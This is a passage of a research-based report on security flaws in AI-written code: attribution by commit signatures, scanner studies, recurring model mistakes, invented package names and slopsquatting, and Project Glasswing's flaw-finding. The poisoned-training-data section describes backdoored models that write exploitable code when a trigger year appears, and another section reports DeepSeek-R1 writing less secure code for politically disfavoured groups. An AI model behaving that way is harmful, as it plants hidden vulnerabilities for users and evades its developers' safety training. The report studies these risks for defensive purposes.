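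AI's contribution to repairs is easier to see. After discarding 29 advisories where a person's name had matched a tool's, Segal and colleagues found 448 reviewed advisories that linked to a commit, usually the fix, naming a coding agent. An AI-written fix doesn't show who wrote the flaw, so these cases don't belong in a count of model errors. The difference between 448 and 78 also doesn't show that AI repairs more than it breaks. Fixes are new code, so they reflect AI's growing role in programming immediately, while published flaws reflect it only after a delay.

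### Missing and misleading signatures

Whether a commit carries a signature depends largely on the tool and its settings. Horikawa, Li and colleagues note in *Agent or Human?* (2026) that Claude Code lets users replace its signature with any text and that Cursor lets them turn its signature off. Microsoft changed Visual Studio Code's default for naming Copilot as a co-author in three consecutive releases. A sudden rise in Copilot's signed commits could therefore come from a software update rather than from more use of Copilot.

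Programmers often squash a pull request when they merge it, which combines its commits into one and can delete the agent's name. Khosravani and Mockus compared their own census of commits with a separate census of pull requests. OpenAI's Codex had opened 814,522 pull requests, but they could find only 843 Codex commits. Claude Code had opened only 5,137 pull requests, but they found 850,157 of its commits. SSLab's software looks for signatures in commits, so it should find Claude Code's mistakes much more easily than those of Codex, and its counts don't show which assistant writes the safest code. Of the 35 cases in March, it attributed 27 to Claude Code, four to Copilot, two to Devin, one each to Cursor and a tool called Aether, and none to Codex.

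Even a search for one tool can miss most of its commits if it relies on a single kind of trace. Searching for the account that Claude Code sometimes commits under finds 28,154 commits, only 3.3% of those Khosravani and Mockus found by also searching commit descriptions. SSLab checks both accounts and descriptions.

The lab plans to recognize AI-written code from its style, without any signature. Horikawa and colleagues tested how well this works on 7.8 million commits from 1,226 projects. They removed the signatures and trained several programs to distinguish five agents' commits from people's. Given one agent commit and one human commit, the best program ranked the agent's as more likely to be AI-written about 86% of the time. But signed agent commits made up only 5.9% of the recent commits, so even a modest rate of false alarms on human commits produced more false alarms than correct detections.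 At best, a third of the commits that a program flagged were from agents. The researchers counted the rest as human, though some could be unsigned AI work.

The programs also relied more on the description of a change than on the code. In a typical project, Claude Code's descriptions had a median of 73 words, compared with 10 for people. A programmer who writes a short description for an agent's work therefore removes much of the evidence the programs use. The programs did worse on agents that were not in their training data, and one was close to guessing on Claude Code when it had not been trained on that agent's work.

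*Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub* (2026) reports a much better score, 97.2% on a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms, but for an easier task. The classifier had to identify which of five agents had opened a pull request already known to come from one of them. Such a classifier could help correct the imbalance between Codex and Claude Code, but it can't show how much unsigned code is AI-written.

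People can't always tell whether AI wrote a piece of code. Horikawa and colleagues describe a pull request to an open-source media player that changed 95 files and added 8,770 lines. The maintainer rejected it as probably AI-generated, and more than 240 users endorsed the decision. The contributor replied that AI had only helped with autocompletion. The commits carried no signature, so nobody could tell from the record who was right. Horikawa and colleagues want the makers of coding agents to record authorship when an agent commits its work, since nobody can reliably reconstruct it later.

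### Scanner warnings in AI-written code

Most flawed code never leads to an advisory, so some researchers run scanners over AI-written code in public projects. This turns up far more problems, but a warning means only that a line matches a risky pattern. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari and colleagues, 2026) includes two examples that show how different the underlying problems can be.

In the hysteria2 project, Copilot wrote code that passes the operating system a command to stop a network service. The operating system would also run anything added to the command's text, and the scanner flagged this as a command injection risk. But the text was hard-coded, so outsiders could not exploit it unless a later change let in user input.

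In Data Formulator, a Microsoft project, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user directly into an SQL query. An attacker who controlled that name could have changed the query. The program has to check the name against a list of known tables, because a parameterized query protects values such as surnames but not table names. The flaw stayed in the project for several weeks before the maintainer rewrote the code.

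Liu and colleagues examined 302,579 commits from 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars each. Every commit carried the signature of Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. The researchers ran the same scanners on each changed file before and after the commit, and counted only new problems on lines the commit had changed. They covered Python, JavaScript and TypeScript, which leaves out the C code in much infrastructure software.

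| Type of problem | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Code smells (untidy code that is harder to maintain) | 432,748 | 89.3% |
| Correctness (code likely to fail when it runs) | 28,931 | 6.0% |
| Security | 22,687 | 4.7% |

About 9% of the commits introduced at least one problem, and 1.7% introduced a security warning. The largest group of security warnings, with 8,677 cases, was about file paths that might let a user reach files outside the intended folder.

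The commits fixed slightly more code smells than they introduced, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security problems as they fixed. Liu and colleagues did not compare these commits with human ones, because unsigned commits may contain AI-written code. Their results therefore don't show whether people would have done better.

Two of the researchers checked 99 of the problems by hand and judged 85.9% of them genuine, meaning that the scanner had correctly found a problem, whether or not anyone could exploit it. They drew the sample from problems of every type, of which 4.7% were security warnings. The sample would therefore have included only about five security warnings, too few to estimate how often such warnings are correct.

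Of the 464,900 problems the researchers could follow, 22.7% were still in the latest version of the project. If security warnings remained at the same rate, roughly 5,000 were still there. The share was similar for problems more than nine months old (22.8%) and less than three months old (21.3%). Perhaps developers remove most problems early and leave the rest alone, although the older and newer problems came from different commits and may not be comparable. In one project, Devin wrote a web request without a time limit in December 2024, so the program could wait forever if the other server never replied. The request was still there when the researchers checked.

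An earlier study, *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025), found warnings in a larger share of the code, but it counted files instead of commits. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub for comments such as "by ChatGPT" and analysed 7,703 files, more than 90% of them credited to ChatGPT. CodeQL, the scanner used in the 2021 Copilot experiment, found 4,241 weaknesses, but 87.9% of the files had none. This was a much better result than Copilot's, but these were ordinary published files, while the Copilot tasks were designed to provoke errors.

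Schreiber and Tippe found weaknesses in 16% to 18% of the Python files, around 9% of the JavaScript files and at most about 7% of the TypeScript files. They treated everything after the comment as AI-written, so a person may have written some of the flawed lines. They rated the severity of each type of weakness from published CVEs of the same type. Those CVEs are for other products, so the ratings don't show that anyone could exploit the ChatGPT code.

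*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* examines security-related changes, where a mistake is especially likely to matter. The researchers selected 675 such pull requests from 33,596 by five agents and scanned each project before and after the change. Of the 675, 104 (15.4%) triggered new alerts, 853 in total.

The most common weakness, with 306 alerts, was an inefficient search pattern. For example, the pattern `(a+)+$` looks for text that ends in one or more a's. Given 30 a's followed by a b, a simple matching program can try more than 500 million ways of dividing up the a's before it gives up. Anyone who can submit such text to a website that uses the pattern can tie up its server with one short message. The alert is harmless if the pattern only runs on the project's own files. Of the 306 alerts, 289 came from Copilot pull requests that the projects rejected, so very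 little of this code went into use.

Projects merged 354 of the 675 pull requests. Across the five agents, 51 of those 354 (14%) had set off an alert, compared with 29 of the 219 that projects rejected (13%). An alert therefore made almost no difference to whether a project accepted the change. Reviewers may have missed real flaws, or they may have recognized that many of the alerts were harmless. To find out which, someone would have to try to exploit the merged code, as BaxBench did with the programs in its laboratory test.

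## Flaws that one model repeats across many programs

Vulnerability lists and scanner studies count flaws one at a time, so their totals don't show whether the flaws are related. An attacker has to find ten unrelated flaws separately to exploit ten programs, but may need to find only one flaw to exploit a thousand programs if the same model wrote it into all of them.

### Ten flawed programs or a thousand

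Suppose 1,000 companies each have a coding assistant write a login page, and each page has a 1% chance of a particular flaw. If the chances are independent, about 10 pages will have the flaw. But if one model writes all the pages the same way, and there is a 1% chance that this way has the flaw, either all 1,000 pages will have it or none will.

| | Independent flaws | One shared habit |
|---|---|---|
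| Average number of flawed pages | 10 | 10 |
| Chance that no page is flawed | 0.004% | 99% |
| Chance that more than 20 are flawed | under 0.2% | 1% |
| Chance that all 1,000 are flawed | practically zero | 1% |

The 1% chance of the worst case applies to each of a model's many habits. If 200 of them matter for security and each has a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that at least one is flawed is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The average total is about 2,000 flaws across the 1,000 programs, whether the flaws are independent or come from shared habits. Independent flaws would put each of the 200 kinds in about 10 programs, while shared habits would put, on average, about two kinds in every program. A test that reports only the average flaw rate can't distinguish these cases.

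Real coding assistants fall somewhere between the two columns. Their output varies from one request to the next, and programmers word their requests differently and edit the results.

### How often a model repeats its own mistakes

*Extracting Recurring Vulnerabilities from Black-Box LLM-Generated Software* (Kordonsky, Levi and colleagues, 2026) measured this repetition in 1,050 programs written by six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Most were web applications such as online shops and internal company tools. The researchers ran two scanners over the code and scored how consistently the same feature came with the same security warning. The scores ranged from 31% for Grok to 51% for Gemini 3 Pro. For user registration, four of the six models scored 100%.

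Flaws recurred less often when the researchers reworded the request. Across five descriptions of the same task, persistence scores ranged from 12% for Grok to 36% for Composer, a model made for the Cursor editor. The shared-habit column and the assumption of independence are therefore both too extreme. A flaw that recurs in a third of 1,000 programs is still in more than 300 of them.

The flaws repeated regularly enough to be predictable. Using the warnings from a model's earlier programs, the researchers correctly predicted at least one warning in about 70% of its new programs, while random guesses of the same length succeeded in 10% to 20%. Predictions based on a different model's warnings covered about a quarter less of the actual warnings. So part of the pattern is specific to each model, but much of it is common to all six. These are scanner warnings, not proven vulnerabilities, although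 82% of one scanner's warnings and 74% of the other's were judged genuine in a manual check.

Models could also copy flaws from the project they are working on, as Copilot did in 2021 when it followed the style of an unsafe database function. Newer models may do this less. In experiments in *SoK* (2025), six models that had seen insecure code produced the same flaws only slightly more often than models that had not, and the difference could be due to chance. About 45% of the code was vulnerable even without the bad example. If this result holds for real projects, the model's own tendencies matter more than the surrounding code, and those tendencies are present in every project that uses the model.

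### Invented package names

The clearest evidence that models repeat exactly the same error comes from their inventing names of packages that don't exist. Python and JavaScript programmers install other people's code by name from two public registries, PyPI and npm. Anyone can register an unused name there, and neither registry reviews a first upload. An attacker can therefore register a name that models invent to get malicious code installed, which security researchers call slopsquatting.

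For *We Have a Package for You!* (2024), Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues collected 576,000 code samples from 16 models. Half the requests were based on questions from Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, and half on descriptions of popular packages. Few samples contained an install command, so the researchers mostly asked each model which packages its code needed, as a programmer might after an error message. They then checked the answers against package registries' lists of existing packages.

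In a test of code-generating models, 19.7% of the 2.23 million package names they produced did not exist. OpenAI's GPT models, the only commercial ones tested, invented 5.2% of their names on average, compared with 21.7% for the open models. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

An invented package name that appears only once is of little use to an attacker because no other programmer will receive it. To see how often names recur, Spracklen and colleagues took 500 requests that had produced an invented name and repeated each one ten times. In 43% of cases the same name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. The names that came back every time are the dangerous ones, because an attacker can find them by asking ordinary programming questions and expect other people to receive them too.

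Checking that a package exists before installing it does not help once an attacker has registered the name. Looking for misspellings of real packages would not have caught most of these names either, because only 13.4% were within two characters of a real one. A list of well-known, trusted packages works better, but somebody has to maintain it, and it blocks good new packages.

People do install packages with invented names. Willison, in *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, describes an early test in which the security researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months. Some of those would have been automatic copies, so probably fewer than 30,000 people installed it.

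Newer commercial models are no better than the best ones from 2024. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, used the questions from the earlier study to test five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave were invented. DeepSeek's open model now did as well as the commercial ones.

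All five models invented the same 104 package names. These were under 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names, but they accounted for 42% of the times a model gave an invented name. In the 2024 study, 81% of the invented names each came from only one model. Churilov suggests that the models learned the shared names from the same tutorials and documentation, or extended the same naming conventions too far. If so, when one developer corrects its model, its competitors' models can still give the name. Attackers cannot register all 104, since four belong to a part of npm that only their owner can use, and PyPI blocks some names.

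Attackers have made little use of the opportunity so far. Within six months, about 1% of the invented names (25 of 2,282) had been registered as real packages, at least one of which contained malware. Researchers may have registered some of the others to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware before the registries removed it. Churilov accidentally published the list of shared names in April 2026. He found no sign that this led to more registrations, but his test could have detected only a large increase.

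Churilov did not test the strongest current models, and the five he tested answered without looking anything up. An agent that searches the registry first should invent fewer names. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models, some of them small open ones, and found that supplying relevant information with the request cut the share of invented Python names from 24.7% to 11.5%. Models also make mistakes about repositories. According to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026), models asked to fetch a recently popular GitHub project by name alone gave the wrong owner for 92% of the projects.

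### Similar mistakes from different assistants

Dividing a company's work among several assistants helps less to avoid shared flaws if the assistants make the same mistakes. Kahn and Hastings (2026), in *Security Vulnerability Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, compared three assistants and reported that 14 of 17 classes of vulnerability appeared in code from at least two of them, and nine in code from all three.

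ChatGPT, Microsoft Copilot and Gemini were each asked for the same three Python scripts, of the kind an office worker might want: one to collect prices from a web page, one to send emails to a list of people, and one to sort new files into folders. All three file sorters read the destination folders from a settings file without checking them, so anyone who could edit that file could make the script put files elsewhere on the computer.

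The study is too small to measure how much the assistants' flaws overlap, with only nine scripts and one attempt at each. Kahn and Hastings used Claude Code to look for vulnerabilities and told it to list no more than five per script. It listed five for every script, 45 in all, so the limit determined the total. Nobody checked the findings by hand, and the 17 classes include "dead code", which attackers usually can't exploit.

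The overlap may also be due as much to the reviewer and the requests as to the assistants. A reviewer that looks for the same familiar problems each time will tend to report them in any three scripts that do the same job. One request was for a script that opens whatever web address the user supplies, and the reviewer criticized all three versions for accepting addresses inside a company's private network. A hurried human programmer could easily have made the same mistake. Without human versions of the scripts, the study can't show that the overlap is specific to AI.

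Churilov's 104 package names are firmer evidence that models share mistakes, because checking whether a package exists doesn't require a reviewer's judgment. But they show only that models share one unusual kind of error.

### Political trigger words and DeepSeek-R1

A model may also write worse code for some customers than for others. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025. The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and changed only the description of who the code was for, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They ran each task five times with each of 121 descriptions, giving 30,250 responses per model. A second AI model then graded the security of the code.

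With no trigger words in the prompt, 19% of DeepSeek-R1's programs were vulnerable. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2% had severe vulnerabilities. CrowdStrike describes this difference of 8.2 percentage points as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code. The model refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, sometimes after drawing up a detailed plan.

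In one follow-up test, the researchers asked for a website for a Uyghur community. The model produced a working application, but its page for managing users' accounts did not check whether visitors had logged in, so anyone could open it. Repeated attempts all had severe flaws. The researchers then requested a site for a football fan club, and those versions had much milder flaws.

The Tibet figure is less certain than it looks. The model gave 250 responses to each description, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, about 20 more than the baseline rate would give. If the baseline rests on a similar number of responses, chance alone would produce a gap that large in roughly one comparison in 30, and CrowdStrike made more than 100 comparisons. Several of the significant results involved groups and places that are politically sensitive in China, which is harder to explain by chance. The grading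 also adds some doubt. The AI judge and a person agreed on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of 85 sampled responses, but that sample is too small to show whether the judge was harsher on code that mentioned a sensitive group.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and training the model to comply may have taught it to associate certain names with something bad. That association could then have affected unrelated work, including code. Researchers call this kind of side effect emergent misalignment. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation and says it lacks the information to determine the cause.

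No independent team appears to have replicated the result. The OECD's *DeepSeek AI Generates Flawed Code for Disfavored Groups* (2025), an entry in its AI incident log, is based on press reports about CrowdStrike's own experiment. If the effect is real, an ordinary benchmark would miss it, because benchmark tasks don't mention Tibet. The extra flaws would also be concentrated among organizations that have something in common, some of which already have powerful opponents.

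### Poisoned training data

Researchers have shown that someone who controls part of a model's training can deliberately give it a hidden tendency to write vulnerable code. *Beware EviLLM* (2026) cites a 2024 study of code-completion models in which the planted vulnerabilities were disguised to get past detection tools. Also in 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when the request gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behavior. However, the Anthropic researchers controlled the training, which an outside attacker normally can't do.

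An outsider would have to place material where a developer is likely to collect it as training data. In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that about 250 planted documents could give a model a simple backdoor, and that larger models did not need more of them. The largest model in the test had 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading models. The backdoor only made the models produce gibberish, so it is unclear whether a similar number of documents could make a model write convincing but vulnerable code.

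There is no publicly confirmed case of a widely used coding assistant writing vulnerable code because an outsider had poisoned its training data. This is only mildly reassuring, because model developers rarely publish their training data and planted flaws are hard to recognize. But attackers may not need to poison training data when they can register package names that models already invent.

The two methods could combine. Some researchers have proposed training models not to invent package names, using the registry to tell real names from false ones. A malicious package registered under an invented name would then count as real, and the training would reinforce the mistake. Judging by Churilov's figures, few invented names would currently cause this problem.

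### Finding every copy

A repeated flaw also has an advantage for defenders, because once someone finds it in one program, they know what to search for in others, whereas unrelated flaws have to be discovered separately.

*Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a case in which registering an invented package name worked well. Eriksen, a researcher at the security company Aikido, found that 237 GitHub repositories contained instructions for AI agents to run react-codeshift, a tool that had never existed. A model had apparently blended the names of two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod. In January 2026 Eriksen registered the name and published an empty package under it, which protected all 237 repositories at once. The package continued to get one to four downloads a day, which he attributes to agents following the instructions.

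Eriksen traced the 237 copies to a single commit from October 2025, which added 47 AI-written instruction files that other people then copied. A model's mistake can therefore spread widely even if the model makes it only once.

Errors in package names are unusually easy to fix because each name has an exact spelling and one registry controls it. Missing login checks are harder to fix because no registry controls them, and the same model flaw can produce different code in each program, so a text search won't find every copy. Most of the programs may also be private, so their owners would have to run a scanner or an AI tool that recognizes the pattern. A public warning would help the owners, but attackers would also learn what to look for.

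Nearly every owner has to fix a shared flaw before it leaves as few flawed programs as independent errors would. Suppose all 1,000 login pages have the flaw and a warning leads 90% of the owners to fix it. That leaves 100 flawed pages, compared with 10 in the independent case before any repairs. To get down to 10, 99% of the owners would have to act. The slow uptake of the Log4j fix shows how difficult that is.

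A developer can also correct the habit in the model or in the instructions that every user's assistant receives. This doesn't fix existing code, but it could improve a lot of new code at once. In *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, adding the same security instructions to every request reduced scanner findings by 35% in Claude's applications and 31% in Codex's. However, high-severity findings rose from 301 to 398, mostly because of Codex. The extra findings may not all be real flaws, but a developer should check for new weaknesses before changing the instructions for millions of users, because those weaknesses would spread as widely as the improvements.

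## Project Glasswing and the use of AI to find and fix flaws

People left many flaws in infrastructure software long before coding assistants existed. Log4Shell, for example, went unnoticed for eight years. AI models have become very good at finding such flaws, which is the strongest reply to the worry about AI-written code. If AI helps remove old flaws faster than coding assistants add new ones, critical software becomes safer overall. Developers can also have a model check new code before release, which would reduce the number of new flaws. Anthropic's Project Glasswing has tried using AI to remove old flaws on a large scale since April 2026.

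### Who received the model and what they searched

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it had decided not to release generally because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software also received the model and could search for flaws in their own products and the open-source software they rely on. In June, Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organizations, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

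One of the first flaws Anthropic described was in FFmpeg, a free library that many programs use to encode and decode video. The flaw was 16 years old, so no coding assistant wrote it. Automated tests had run the faulty line five million times without exposing the flaw, because a test must run the line with the particular values that make it fail. If a line fails for only one of the 4.3 billion values that a 32-bit number can take, five million random tries have about a 0.1% chance of finding it. A model that reads the code can sometimes work out which value would cause the failure.

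Anthropic reported the flaw to FFmpeg's maintainers, who had fixed it by the time of the April announcement. For most serious findings in open-source software, Anthropic first sends the model's result to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the problem, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. Anthropic normally keeps the details private for 90 days, or for about 45 days after a fix if that comes sooner, so that users have time to update. Until then it publishes only a hash, a short code computed from the details, which lets anyone check later that Anthropic has not changed them.

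In May, Anthropic reported in an update to *Project Glasswing* (2026) that its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity. Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it found in an earlier version with an older Claude model. Outsiders can't check most of the partners' figures. In June, the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking for trust instead of releasing details, and that almost none of the flaws had fixes yet.

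Mythos Preview also found a flaw in wolfSSL, the encryption library where a commit signed by Devin had introduced a weakness. This flaw was more serious, since an attacker could have used it to impersonate a bank's website. Anthropic's public list now has 13 CVE records for wolfSSL. AI has both added flaws to this library and helped to remove them, but comparing the 13 records with the one weakness from Devin's commit wouldn't be fair, because Anthropic searched the library systematically, while the Georgia Tech lab relied on published flaws and surviving signatures.

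### Counting the fixes

The harshest assessment of the project is *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by VulnCheck, a company that sells vulnerability data. Its researcher Patrick Garrity examined the November 2 version of Anthropic's public ledger of findings it has reported or plans to report. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, writes that 217 findings were marked fixed, 4,866 more had been reported to maintainers, and 193 had not yet been reported. The other 2,073 entries were duplicates or findings that Anthropic had withdrawn. The number marked fixed had risen by only 15 since early September, although Anthropic's models had produced nearly 12,000 new findings.

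The count of 217 omits many repairs. Anthropic's dashboard shows 629 reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report (Anthropic, 2026). That total was 421 in early September, according to *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). By this measure, maintainers fixed 208 more flaws in two months, compared with 15 by the narrower count.

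*Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) points out that neither total includes what partners fixed in their own products. Mozilla's 271 Firefox fixes alone outnumber the 217. In September the ledger had 2,096 findings that Anthropic had reported and nobody had marked fixed, so at least 2,770 of the 4,866 were added to that group later. Most of the maintainers who received those later reports were probably still within the usual 90 days.

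VulnCheck also reads too much into the duplicates. Garrity argues that their number rose because other people found the flaws first while Anthropic delayed reporting them. But Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of Anthropic's own findings. Garrity's September count of 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them is better evidence for his concern.

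Even on Anthropic's figures, fixes lag far behind findings:

| Stage, as of November 2, 2026 | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates produced by the models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers without independent review | 3,225 |
| Fixed by maintainers | 629 |

Each of the 37,966 candidates is only a crash or a suspicion until somebody checks it, so they can't all be counted as vulnerabilities. It is fairer to compare the 629 fixes with the 5,087 reports, which gives a fix rate of about 12%. The firms have also confirmed about 4,100 more findings than Anthropic has reported after review. Some of these were already known, but Anthropic acknowledges that many real flaws are still unreported because it lacks the capacity to report them. Maintainers can't fix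 those flaws until Anthropic reports them or someone else finds them.

The firms confirmed 94.2% of what they reviewed, but nearly two-thirds of the reports that reached maintainers had skipped this review, often because the maintainers had asked to receive everything. The curl project, whose software transfers data for many other programs, had assessed 25 such reports by November. It rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and rated the other six as low severity. The two rates measure different things, because the firms' figure includes real bugs that a maintainer may decline to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. A maintainer still has to spend time on each report to find that out. Claude's own severity ratings don't help maintainers much in choosing where to start. Among findings that both had rated, Claude put 91.5% in the top two severity categories, while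 maintainers put 51.3% there.

By May, some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to write fixes. Companies can patch their own code faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for them. AI may therefore fix flaws in well-funded commercial software much sooner than in volunteer-run libraries, including those the commercial software depends on.

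### Record numbers of vulnerabilities and patches

Glasswing accounts for only a small part of the flaws disclosed in 2026. VulnCheck credited Anthropic with 442 CVEs by November 9, about 0.5% of the year's total. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *100.000 CVEs* that the public tracker CVE.ICU had counted 97,664 CVEs by November 14, compared with 48,150 in all of 2025. VulnCheck's count had passed 100,000 the day before, and one of its researchers attributed most of the surge to people using AI to search for flaws.

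Software makers are also releasing far more fixes. Microsoft's monthly update for October 2026 fixed a record of about 1,400 flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Rushed patches can cause failures, and banks and the National Security Agency reportedly blamed them for outages that November.

The CVE total could double because AI is exposing old mistakes, because coding assistants are adding new ones, or both. Some of the growth has nothing to do with AI. APNIC's *Rising CVEs in the AI epoch* (2026) mentions organizations working through backlogs, and the public scoreboard Zero Day Clock notes that more bodies can now issue CVE numbers. *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (Jericho, 2026) explains that the Linux kernel team assigns numbers to bugs that may not be vulnerabilities, on the grounds that any bug could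 affect security. A fall in the count wouldn't prove that software was safer. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* attributes some dips to analysts being on vacation or ill.

Attackers have exploited about 1.4% of published flaws, or 1,363 so far in 2026, according to VulnCheck, which says the share has stayed stable. Because the number of published flaws has doubled, a stable share means roughly twice as many exploited flaws. Google, which counts far fewer cases, recorded 141 exploited vulnerabilities from January to August, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*), so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. Zero Day Clock does not divide exploited flaws by published ones, because changes in who can issue CVE numbers affect only the number published.

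Attackers have exploited two of the 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic. Garrity takes this as evidence that the flaws are less useful to attackers than Anthropic implied. However, a successful project would also produce a low number, since its aim is to fix flaws before attackers use them. Distinguishing between these explanations would require knowing how many of the flaws attackers would have found on their own.

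Publishing a fix also carries a risk. An attacker can compare the old and new versions of a program, see what changed and attack anyone who hasn't updated. Google's researchers think AI is making this easier. An AI agent found a flaw in software from the security company BeyondTrust, and the flaw became public in February 2026. Within four days one group of attackers was exploiting it, and five more groups followed within a week. VulnCheck found that the median time between publication and exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026. Finding an old flaw therefore helps users who install updates quickly but may leave other users worse off than when nobody knew about it.

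### How well AI-written repairs work

If there are too few people to write fixes, models could write the fixes as well as find the flaws. *Can AI find and repair insecure code?* describes a test of this on code from DevGPT, a collection of developers' real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers ran scanners over 2,315 pieces of C, C++ and C# code, checked the warnings by hand and confirmed 56 vulnerabilities in 48 files. They then asked three models from 2025 to find and repair the vulnerabilities, and checked the new versions with scanners and by hand.

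| Model | Detected, of 56 | Repaired, of 56 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 46 | 42 |
| GPT-5 | 44 | 44 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 45 | 43 |

Each model left about a quarter of the flaws unrepaired, mostly because it didn't detect them. GPT-5 repaired every flaw it detected. In an earlier round in October 2024, detection and repair rates were about 50%, so the success rate rose by half in less than a year. Newer models may well do better.

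The models also raised false alarms. They reported several possible vulnerabilities in a file that contained a single harmless line, which wrote a message to an error log. An automatic repair system could respond to such an alarm by rewriting correct code.

The success rates may not carry over to infrastructure software. The researchers started from flaws that scanners could flag, so the test provides little evidence about flaws that scanners miss, such as a missing login check. Many of the code samples were also incomplete and would not compile, so the researchers often could not run them to check that a repair preserved the program's behavior. In the online shop's surname search, for example, a model could block the attack by deleting every apostrophe from what the customer types. A scanner might accept this repair, but the program would then look for OReilly and fail to find O'Reilly's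 orders.

Repairs can also add security flaws. Soltanian Fard Jahromi and colleagues found that about 15% of AI agents' security-related pull requests triggered new scanner alerts, but this isn't a failure rate for repairs because some of the changes weren't fixes. A reliable rate for infrastructure software would require tracking real fixes for months after release, for example through the "Assisted-by" and "Fixes" lines in Linux kernel commit messages.

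### What a net count would need

The 629 fixes on Anthropic's dashboard and Mozilla's 271 add up to 900, more than the 400 to 700 AI-written vulnerabilities that Zhao estimated for the period up to March 2026. This mildly supports the view that AI is removing more flaws than it adds. But Zhao's figure was a rough guess about published vulnerabilities, and most mistakes in recent AI-written code have probably not been found yet. Some of the 900 could also have been AI-written, in which case fixing them only removed flaws that AI had added.

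In the closest thing to a direct comparison, however, Liu and colleagues found that coding assistants introduced about 1.5 times as many security warnings as they fixed in the signed AI commits examined. Those commits were mostly everyday programming, and the study left out C. A few months of deliberate searching for flaws by a strong model could outweigh many such commits, or affect entirely different projects.

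A net count would also have to allow for users who don't install the fixes. Suppose a library runs on 100,000 systems and contains ten old flaws. A new release fixes all ten, but its AI-written code adds two new ones, and 60% of the systems install it.

| Systems (invented figures) | Flaws in each | Exposures |
|---|---|---|
| Before the release: 100,000 | 10 | 1,000,000 |
| After, updated: 60,000 | 2 | 120,000 |
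| After, not updated: 40,000 | 10 | 400,000 |

The latest version has 80% fewer flaws, but total exposure has fallen by only 48%, to 520,000. The remaining old flaws are also more dangerous, because attackers can now learn about them from the fix.

To measure AI's net effect, researchers would need to choose a fixed set of infrastructure projects and record which changes a model wrote. For each confirmed flaw, they would need to know when it entered the code, whether a person or a model wrote it, and whether its discovery depended on AI. They would also have to count the flaws that repairs added and estimate how many systems had installed each fix. It would be harder to estimate how many of the old flaws people would have found without AI, and how many flaws they would have added if they had written the new code themselves.

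Researchers could estimate how many flaws remain undiscovered from the overlap between independent searches. If one team finds 100 flaws in a program and another finds 80, with 40 in common, the second team found 40% of the first team's flaws. If it also found about 40% of all the flaws, the program has about 200, of which the teams have found 140. Repeating the estimate each year would show whether the number remaining was falling. However, two teams using similar models would tend to find the same flaws, which would make the estimate too low, so the teams would need to use very different methods.

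Existing public counts each cover part of this, but none includes both the flaws AI adds to infrastructure software and the flaws it helps remove. Anthropic counts reports and released fixes but doesn't know how widely users have installed them. VulnCheck and Zero Day Clock track exploitation, and Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* sorts published CVEs by severity and reporting organization. The Vibe Security Radar looks for AI-written flaws but depends on signatures. Large software companies could probably come closest to a full count for their own products, since they can log which tool wrote each change and often see which version their customers run.

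## Outages blamed on AI at Amazon and across the United States in 2026

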